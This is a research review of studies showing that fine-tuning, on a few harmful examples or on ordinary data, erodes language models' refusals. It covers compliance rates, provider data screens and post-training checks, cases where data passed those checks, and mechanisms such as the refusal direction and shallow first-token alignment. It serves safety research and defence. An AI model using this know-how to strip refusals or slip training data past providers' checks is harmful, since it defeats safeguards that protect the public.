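learning rate × (E × N / B) × (h / N) × G = learning rate × (E × h / B) × G

where G is the average push from one harmful example. N cancels out. Adding harmless examples dilutes each step but adds steps in proportion, so on this estimate only the number of harmful examples matters and their share does not. The estimate ignores two things, however. G shrinks as the model learns to comply, and the harmless examples also move the weights, possibly back towards refusal and possibly further away from it.

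Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran the main experiment on harmful examples diluted with harmless ones. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful (0% to 2%). Most examples were passages from books, cut in two so that the model learned to continue them. They trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five epochs with LoRA. After each epoch they measured the StrongREJECT score on 50 harmful requests and subtracted the starting model's score.

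Training sets with a higher share of harmful examples generally led to more harmful answers. But every set was the same size, so the number of harmful examples rose with the share, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Separating them would require sets with the same harmful examples and different amounts of harmless data.

Bowen and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these sets, so their results can be roughly compared with those of Qi and colleagues. The largest harmful set in both studies was 100 examples, used for five epochs. Qi and colleagues trained on their examples alone, and the model then complied with nine in ten requests. Bowen and colleagues diluted theirs to 2% of the training data and found only what they call a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. This suggests that dilution gives some protection, but the studies also used different harmful examples, model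 versions and measures.

Hossain and colleagues also found that a short training run can do serious damage even when 98% of the data is harmless. They tested a weakened version of their harmful fine-tuning, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful examples, and searched for the settings that did the most damage. The highest StrongREJECT score was 0.39 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.56 for Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 without those limits. This comparison also changes both the harmful share and the amount of training, so it can't separate their effects. Still, a score of 0.39 means that the model answered at least 39% of the harmful requests.

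### Model size

Bowen and colleagues found that larger models held on to their refusals less well on average, even though their developers often put more work into them. They fitted the change in StrongREJECT score to the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences in model family and in the share of harmful examples. The slope was 0.037 after one epoch and 0.063 (standard error 0.020) after five.

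The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, so the size of the effect is uncertain. With natural logarithms, the usual default in statistical software, a model with ten times as many parameters would gain an extra 0.063 × 2.3 = 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. With base-10 logarithms, it would gain 0.06. Over the whole range, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the difference would be about 0.24 or 0.11, respectively. Either difference is small compared with the effect of adding the harmful data, if the other studies in this record are a guide.

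The slope has at least two possible explanations. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may learn to comply faster. They also write better answers, which raises their StrongREJECT scores even if they refuse just as often. The slope is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much more harm a larger tuned model could do, but a less reliable estimate of how many more requests it would answer.

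One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the reverse trend, with larger versions losing less. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they corrected for having picked out the most unusual of eight families. With that correction, they still estimated a 96% probability that the reverse trend was real after five epochs of fine-tuning. The smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may reflect a weak small model rather than an especially robust large one.

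They also checked whether the effect of model size fades when the harmful share is low. It seemed to after one epoch, but they found no sign of this from the second epoch on. The data don't cover shares below 0.5%, where much accidental contamination presumably falls. Two years later, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed how safety problems change with model size and listed no other reported trend for harmful fine-tuning.

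### Newer models

Hossain and colleagues have since used LoRA to fine-tune two large models on 64 harmful examples. They tried 30 combinations of training settings for each model and reported the most harmful result, so the scores measure what a determined person could achieve. Qwen3 32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, so they must have answered at least 86% and 93% of the requests. The 8-billion-parameter versions scored 0.81 and 0.83, even though the researchers ran longer searches for models of that size. The larger models were again slightly more harmful, but this adds little to the evidence on size because there were only two pairs of models and the score rewards good writing. The results do show that refusals in these newer models were about as easy to remove as refusals in models from 2023.

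Far fewer than 64 examples may be enough. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that training on a single prompt weakened refusals in 15 open models.

The table brings the record together. Percentages are harmful compliance rates unless it says otherwise.

| Year | Model | Harmful examples | Method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 / 50 / 100 | OpenAI's service | 1.8% to 88.8% / 87.0% / 91.8% | Qi and colleagues |
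| 2023 | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 / 50 / 100 | Full fine-tuning | 0.3% to 50.0% / 80.3% / 80.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| 2023 | Llama 2 13B Chat | 50 / 100 / 500 / 2,000 | Full fine-tuning | 0% to 93.0% / 99.5% / 100% / 100% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2023 | Seven other models, 7B and 13B | 100 | Full fine-tuning | 0–25.5% to 98.0–99.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 340 | OpenAI's service | 6.8% to 94.9% | Zhan and colleagues |
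| 2023 | Llama 2 70B Chat | Not published | LoRA | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% | Lermen and colleagues |
| 2024 | 24 open models, 1.5B to 72B | 25 to 100 in a set of 5,000 | LoRA | StrongREJECT score rose more in larger models | Bowen and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen3 32B | 64 | LoRA, worst of 30 runs | StrongREJECT score of 0.86 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 2026 | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 64 | LoRA, worst of 30 runs | StrongREJECT score of 0.93 | Hossain and colleagues |

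### What providers screen for

Screening of uploaded data was weak in 2023. None of Qi and colleagues' 100 openly harmful examples triggered OpenAI's checks. When the researchers ran the same examples through three public moderation tools, OpenAI's own tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the highest rate for any of the three was 27%, on the answers. Their GPT-4 judge, however, gave all 100 examples the highest harm rating, so a model that assessed the meaning of the text could already detect openly harmful data.

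OpenAI added checks as it opened newer models to fine-tuning. It doesn't publish full details, but Bowen and colleagues reconstructed a history from outside the company. Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which began in August 2023, seemed to have no special safeguards. That November, OpenAI opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to selected customers and screened the data they uploaded. According to *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), the screen blocked small datasets made up of harmful examples. After reporting their results to OpenAI, Zhan and colleagues found that it was filtering some harmful prompts, but their own training examples still got through. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to fine-tuning in the summer of 2024, it began testing the tuned model as well as the data.

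In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, the data screen let through every mixture of book passages and harmful answers, probably because so few of the examples were harmful. The second check, a test after training, blocked all eight of the resulting GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models. Testing the tuned model can detect lost refusals whatever caused them, whereas screening the data means predicting how the examples will affect the model.

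That test was also erratic. Bowen and colleagues submitted two GPT-4o fine-tuning jobs with book passages and no harmful examples. OpenAI blocked one of them, along with both of the equivalent jobs for GPT-4o mini. The blocks may have been false alarms, or the passages may have weakened the models' refusals, which harmless data can do. Bowen and colleagues also found that training data can pass both checks and still remove nearly all of a model's refusals.

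Providers now commonly use both kinds of check. When Microsoft stops a job because of the data, it tells the customer which types of harm it found, such as hate or violence, and doesn't charge for the job. OpenAI seems to test tuned models for refusals specifically, since a thread on its developer forum, last active in March 2026, discusses a moderation test called "refusals_v3" that failed to run on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists moderating the tuned model's replies during use as a further defence. It also warns that a tuned model can look harmless in testing and misbehave only under conditions the tester doesn't know about.

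Customers complain about these checks. In a forum thread called *Fine-tuning blocked*, users say that OpenAI rejected training files they considered clean, without explaining why. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer's model had passed OpenAI's tests, but a new one trained on the same data with the same settings failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem. These complaints show that the same data can pass once and fail later, but not how often the checks go wrong.

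The old results on OpenAI's models no longer describe what its customers would get. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide now lists three GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, and none of the studies in the table tested any of them. Someone who uploaded Qi and colleagues' ten examples today would be training a different model and would face checks that did not exist when they ran the experiment. The results still show how easily fine-tuning eroded refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when no checks blocked it, and open-weight models can still be fine-tuned without such checks.

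## What ordinary, harmless training data does

Benign data can erode refusals too, but much less predictably than harmful data. Some models were about as safe after training on thousands of harmless examples as before, while others lost most of their refusals. The results seem to differ mainly because the studies used different kinds of data and starting models. The age of the models, the length of training and the choice of judge explain less of the difference.

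### General instruction data

Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch on the general-purpose datasets Alpaca and Dolly. For Llama, they used the officially recommended batch size and learning rate. The share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. Training Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images, raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%.

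The models still refused most requests, and refused them fairly cleanly. After Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies had an average harm rating of 2.47 out of 5, and 31.8% of them scored 5. The other replies must therefore have averaged

(2.47 − 0.318 × 5) / 0.682 = 1.3

where 1 is the lowest possible rating. The same calculation gives 1.1 to 1.2 for the other four runs. After 100 harmful examples, by contrast, even the replies that fell short of a 5 averaged 2.7 for Llama. Benign data left these models refusing most requests outright and answering a minority in full, whereas harmful data weakened nearly every reply.

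In all five runs, refusals weakened most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Each category has only 30 requests, so each result is rough, but the same four categories are unlikely to come out worst every time by chance. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these topics less well, or that the pretraining text was uneven. Whatever the cause, an average over all topics can hide a large loss in the one that matters most to a particular business.

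### Mathematics and science questions

In 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues got a more reassuring result from benign fine-tuning. They chose tasks with checkable answers, trained for five epochs and tested the models after each one. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while task accuracy kept improving. At the end of training, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as when they started. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was more harmful on average.

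The table shows the percentage of 1,840 harmful requests that drew a reply Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe. For each task, it uses the version of the model with the best task accuracy, which a practitioner would probably deploy. It leaves out the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks because Llama Guard 3's verdicts were unreliable for them.

| Model | Before | After mathematics (GSM8K) | After science (Science10k) |
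|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Except in Qwen3 4B, the rate of unsafe replies changed by no more than two percentage points, or about 34 requests. After the mathematics training, Qwen3 4B gave about 340 fewer unsafe replies to the same requests, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 57.7% to 72.8%. It had started with by far the highest rate of unsafe replies of the four models, so it had the most room to improve.

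### Why the results differ

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) trained old and newer models in the same way, and refusals weakened at least as much in the newer ones. After one epoch on Dolly with LoRA, the harmful compliance rate on 382 requests rose from 0% to 21.4% for Llama 2 7B, from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0% to 24.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. This comparison is a good test of one possible explanation, that developers have made refusals sturdier since Qi and colleagues tested models from 2023. Bach and colleagues were testing a method for restoring refusals, so they had reason to choose a setting with a clear loss to repair, but that would not explain why the newer models did no better than Llama 2.

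Their results also make it less likely that the judge is the main explanation. They used Llama Guard 3, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did, and added human review. With this judge, Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no change after training on mathematics but a rise of 24 points after training on Dolly, though the test requests were different.

Stopping early is harder to rule out, because Qi and colleagues' one-epoch runs may have ended before any recovery could begin. Dolly has 14,624 examples in the version that Fraser and colleagues took from Qi and colleagues, so one epoch in batches of 128 is about 114 training steps. In the later study, one epoch of mathematics took about 467 steps, and harmfulness began to fall only after one or two epochs. When Qi and colleagues trained for more epochs on Alpaca, compliance did not necessarily rise further. They attributed this to overfitted models giving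 worse answers.

However, longer training doesn't reliably bring refusals back. Fraser and colleagues trained on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, or about 1,140 steps, and compliance either stayed elevated or kept rising. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, so their models may have changed less. Nobody has yet explained why refusals sometimes recover, and practitioners can't count on it happening.

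Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to follow all kinds of instructions, while a set of mathematics problems teaches a narrow skill. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *SafeTune*. They trained four models with LoRA for one epoch on up to five kinds of benign data and measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven test sets. The table shows the starting refusal rate as a percentage and the change after training in percentage points.

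| Model | Before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. The mathematics and Dolly columns differ greatly for every model, although the training recipe and tests were the same. Training on mathematics did little damage after a single epoch, so the mild results in the other study do not depend on refusals recovering later in training.

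But a clear task goal is not what protects the model, because code, medical and legal questions also have answers that can be scored, and training on them lowered the Llama models' refusal rates by 16 to 65 points. The starting model also matters, since the code data that removed most of Llama 3.2 3B's refusals hardly affected Qwen3 4B. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps, such as the one between medical and legal data for Llama 3.1 8B, could easily be noise.

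Qwen3 4B appears in both studies, with seemingly opposite results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found far fewer unsafe replies after mathematics training, while Seth and colleagues found slightly fewer refusals. Both results could hold if the model refused no more often than before but wrote answers that Llama Guard rates as less harmful, perhaps because they are shorter or vaguer. This is only a guess, since the two teams also trained for different lengths of time and used different requests. Even so, the 18-point improvement is only weak evidence that mathematics training makes a model refuse more.

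Results for mathematics are not entirely consistent either. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes another method for preserving refusals, reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. Mathematics is probably among the less damaging kinds of training data, but anyone who fine-tunes on it still needs to test the model's safety afterward.

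### Medicine, law and finance

Many people fine-tune models for use in a particular profession, and two case studies by Seth and colleagues resemble that use. In one, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a test of medical knowledge stayed the same, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

In the other, they trained a model to assess credit risk on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited it to break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. All the fair-lending percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests about 24 prompts, so refusals may have fallen only from two to none. Seth and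 colleagues overstate this loss by calling it a collapse. The increase in biased justifications, which would be from 16 replies to 23, is more convincing. The model already handled fair-lending prompts poorly before this training, and the general test gave little sign of the problem before or after.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, for medicine, law and finance, refused all 100 plain requests from AdvBench, a common test set, but complied with 28.8%, 17.0% and 8.5% respectively of harmful requests from their own fields. A finance version of Gemma 2 9B complied with 21% of the plain requests and 72% of the financial ones. The paper doesn't report the same tests for the original models,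 so the gap may have existed before fine-tuning. The results are therefore better evidence about how to test a specialised model than about how specialised data affects it.

Comparisons that include the starting models show no consistent effect of medical fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several published medical models with the models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its starting model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Their developers chose their own data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of these differences. Still, knowing that a model was fine-tuned on medical data isn't enough to predict whether it will keep its refusals.

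General safety tests can also give different results for the same specialised model. Seth and colleagues' medically trained version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

### One task after another

Companies often fine-tune the same model repeatedly as new tasks come up. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) studied how refusals change over this process. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three benign tasks with 5,000 examples each: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They trained each model on the tasks in all six possible orders, with three epochs of LoRA per task and no safety data. After each task, they tested the model on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

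The table shows the harmful compliance rate after all three tasks, as a percentage.

| Order of tasks | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 | 5.8 |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5 | 27.9 |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8 | 33.8 |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2 | 43.3 |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6 | 52.1 |

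Every order raised the rate, by 17 points on average for Mistral and 28 for Llama. Llama ended up complying with between a fifth and a half of the requests, depending only on the order of the same 15,000 examples. The last task accounts for much of that spread. Llama's average was 22% when code came last, 31% when summaries did and 48% when science did. The tasks ranked the same way for Mistral, and did so again when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the Mistral runs with another random seed, though the gaps were smaller.

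As Llama's first task, science questions raised its compliance rate only from 5.8% to 10.4%, which fits the mild effect of science data on the 8-billion-parameter models in the earlier study. They raised the rate much more after the other two tasks, by 13 points in one order and 22 in the other. Code raised the rate sharply as the first task, from 5.8% to 30.4% for Llama, but lowered it as the last task, in both models and both orders. Llama's rate immediately after code was between 20% and 30% wherever code came in the sequence, while its rate immediately after science questions ranged from 10% to 52%.

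A dataset's effect on refusals depends on the model's earlier training, so a team can't work out the combined effect of several tasks by testing each one separately and adding up the losses in refusals. It needs to test the model again after every round of fine-tuning.

The fall after a final round of code does not mean that the model had regained its tendency to refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured over-refusal with 500 harmless but alarming-sounding requests. Llama refused 72.4% of them before training and 12.3% on average after the three tasks, with little variation between orders. It had become less likely to refuse anything, even after the orders that ended in code. Some users would welcome that change, but a falling over-refusal rate can also be a warning sign.

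Refusals can erode over successive rounds of fine-tuning even when every round uses the same task. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three rounds, compliance rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. A single round of 5,000 code examples, with the same number of training steps, produced a similar rise for Llama (24.6 points) but less than half the rise for Mistral (7.1 points).

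Chance variation between training runs does not explain the main results. When the training order was code, then summaries, then science, the final rate had a standard deviation across three seeds of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. How much refusals erode does depend on the starting model. Gemma 2 9B began at 2.1% and ended between 5.8% and 15.4% across the six orders, far less erosion than in Llama 3 8B, which started at a similar rate.

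These runs also help settle the disagreement over benign data. The learning rate, batch size and LoRA rank were close to those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, and each task took 936 steps, long enough for the recovery they saw to have begun. Yet after one round of training on code or summaries, Llama's compliance was still about five times its starting rate. This suggests that the results differ more because of the content of the data than the length of training.

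### Benign and harmful doses for the same model

Researchers have tested four models with both benign and harmful data. The table shows the harmful compliance rate after each.

| Model | Benign data | Rate after benign data | Harmful data | Rate after harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca / Dolly, one epoch | 31.8% / 23.9% | 10 examples, five epochs | 88.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca / Dolly, one epoch | 16.1% / 12.1% | 10 examples, five epochs | 50.0% |
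| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15,000 examples from three tasks, three epochs | 19.6% to 52.1% | Worst run found | At least 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7,473 mathematics problems, up to five epochs | 7.0% | Worst run found | At least 81% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because Qi and colleagues used the same requests and judge throughout. In the other two, the benign figures come from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado and from Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The harmful figures come from Hossain and colleagues, who searched for the most damaging settings and used a different measure. Part of the gap in those rows therefore comes from comparing ordinary use with a determined attempt to do damage.

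For Llama 2, the doses can be compared more closely. One epoch of Dolly showed the model 14,624 benign examples and raised its compliance by 11.5 points. Five epochs of ten harmful examples showed it 50 and raised its compliance by 49.7 points. Per example shown, that is

benign: 11.5 / 14,624 = 0.0008 points

harmful: 49.7 / 50 = 0.99 points

By this count, a harmful example did over 1,200 times as much damage as a benign one. But the harmful run used small batches and a higher learning rate, so each example had more influence on the weights. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough measure of how far training could move the weights:

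benign: 114 × 0.00002 = 0.0023

harmful: 5 × 0.00005 = 0.00025

On this measure the benign run was about nine times as long, and the harmful data did about 40 times as much damage for the same amount of movement. Neither ratio would hold for other amounts of training, because the effect of harmful data levels off after the first few dozen examples. Still, the benign run was much longer and did much less harm, so the damage from benign data is not just a matter of changing the weights.

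With some combinations of model and dataset, benign data can erode refusals as much as harmful data does. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on code for one epoch, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 78.1% to 13.6%. The harmful compliance rate may be lower than 86.4%, because some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been useless. A developer who had trained that model to write code would still have had no reason to suspect the data.

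## Why small updates remove refusals, and which data will do it

A short round of fine-tuning can remove refusals largely because refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its reply to a harmful request. Experiments support this well, but researchers disagree more about what changes inside the model. No existing score reliably predicts how much a harmless-looking dataset will weaken refusals, although some can rank its examples by risk.

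### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with the pretrained models they came from, one token at a time. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and gave both models each request together with the first part of its answer. At each position k, they measured how differently the two models would continue, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

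D(k) = Σ p_aligned(v) × log [p_aligned(v) / p_pretrained(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and both probabilities depend on the request and the answer's first k − 1 tokens. D(k) is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

The divergence between the aligned and pretrained versions of both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. The aligned models were unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but if given the beginning of one, they continued it much as the pretrained models did. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

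They also made the pretrained models, which had no refusal training, begin their replies with a stock refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies from Llama 2 7B fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit of refusal training by teaching the model to open with a refusal, and the usual methods do little to teach it more. People who write safety data don't write answers that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

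The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two factors:

p(answer) = p(opening) × p(rest, given the opening)

Refusal training lowers the probability of a compliant opening but mostly leaves alone the probability of the rest of the answer given that opening, so harmful data only has to restore the first. The gradients are also largest at the opening. For a target token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for that token is p − 1. Its magnitude is therefore 0.99 for a compliant opening token with probability 0.01, but only 0.1 for a later token with probability 0.9.

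Qi, Panda and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. The early tokens had the largest gradients and changed the most. The harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When they repeated the experiment with a penalty that mainly restrained changes to the first five tokens, the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is strong evidence that harmful data erodes refusals through its effect on the early tokens.

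The explanation works less well for benign data. Gemma's refusals were shallow by the same measurement, and harmful data raised its compliance to 81.6%. Yet training on dialogue summaries raised Gemma's compliance only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while it raised Llama's from 1.5% to 23.4%. Shallow refusals are easy to remove, but something else must determine whether a particular benign dataset removes them.

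Making refusals deeper doesn't fully protect them either. A version of Llama trained to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning on benign data, but harmful data could still remove them. Developers can partly control the depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of preference training raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models.

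### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector of numbers, usually thousands of them, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the activations at one layer and token position for n = 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other:

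r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful request) − (1/n) Σ x(harmless request)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes experiments on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the part of a model's activations that lay along one vector, called the refusal direction, stopped most refusals of harmful requests. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

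If refusals depend on one direction among thousands, a small update could disable them. A change to a weight matrix that affects its output along only one direction has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA adapter can have. The experiment shows that removing the direction can remove refusals, but not that fine-tuning works this way. Even with the direction removed, the three Llama 2 models complied with only 4.4% to 22.6% of a set of HarmBench requests under their default system prompts.

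Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction while they fine-tuned models on their three benign tasks. They also trained versions with replay, which mixes earlier kinds of data, here 500 harmful and harmless requests, into each new task. Supervised replay trained the model to reproduce written refusals and answers, while distillation trained it to match the starting model's output scores on the same examples.

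The table shows averages over three task orders. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction has not turned. The researchers tested the model on 60 harmful requests, and the last column shows the share of refusals that disappeared when they removed the model's current direction.

| Model | Training | Similarity to original direction | Harmful compliance rate | Refusals lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
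| Mistral 7B | None | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

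On Mistral, task training and supervised replay turned the direction by about the same amount, but the model complied with 70% of harmful requests after task training and 1% after supervised replay. The size of the turn is therefore a poor indicator of whether refusals have survived. The negative figure for Mistral means that removing the direction increased refusals, but by then the model was refusing only about nine of the 60 requests, so a few replies could account for it.

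After supervised replay, Llama refused all 60 requests, and the most surprising result is that removing its refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. Replay may have taught it a way of refusing that doesn't depend on this direction. Or the signal may have moved, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado could have missed because they measured it at the same layer and token position throughout. Either way, someone checking a fine-tuned model can't use the direction as a substitute for a safety test.

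Other work also suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and found that safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals based on a lack of ability. Removing a direction left some refusal components in place. According to a review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for detecting harm and for refusing, so a model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

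### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that a model still recognises harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, but that the fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns this recognition into a refusal. When they trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, its harmful compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for a version with 10,000 additional safety examples rose from 0% to 59.6%.

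These losses are far larger than those in most other studies of Alpaca. The training also lowered the original model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, a larger drop than the mild decline the paper describes. This explanation may therefore fit harsh training better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues decoded the model's activations at each layer as if they were the final output. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the layers, but the scores of compliance tokens rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that fine-tuning had outweighed the tendency to refuse without erasing it.

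Their causal test provides little evidence about which layer caused the loss of refusals. They copied the final layer's activation at the start of the reply from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin between refusal and compliance scores, and they concluded that the final layer is the main cause of the loss. But the model computes its first token from that activation alone, so copying it would restore nearly the whole margin even if fine-tuning had made the crucial change in a much earlier layer.

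Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, or how strongly the probability of a response changes with small changes in the weights. In one matrix of the final layer, sharpness increased 11.2 times for refusals but only 1.2 times for answers to science questions. They see this as the point where the routing breaks. But they calculated sharpness from the gradients of the refusals' log-probabilities, and these gradients grow when refusals become less likely, just as unlikely opening tokens produce the largest updates, so the increase could be a result of losing refusals rather than a cause.

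The speed of recovery is better evidence. After the 100-example run, ten safety examples brought the compliance rate back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn which requests are harmful. Guo and colleagues also point out that starting each reply with an apology lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. This is weaker evidence, because similar openings also worked on pretrained models that had never learned to refuse.

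Two other studies support the idea that recognition and refusal can separate:

- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that aligned models' activations still clearly indicate harmful content deep into a response, if the researcher reads them at an inserted marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.
- Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned models that take speech as input while keeping the audio component frozen. The models still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it.

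Roh and colleagues think text models are different, because fine-tuning can overwrite both abilities in the same weights. Guo and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least for a brief run on benign data. Nobody has yet shown how much recognition survives longer training.

### Springing back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility of alignment by the sizes of the datasets. Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so better prediction means shorter files. They then consider a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a still smaller fine-tuning dataset D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well, and they derive that, roughly,

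(loss of fit to D₂) / (loss of fit to D₁) ≈ (size of D₁) / (size of D₂)

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model would lose its fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. In their experiments, performance fell quickly at first, then slowly as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. This effect was stronger in larger models, consistent with the average trend Bowen and colleagues found for harmful data.

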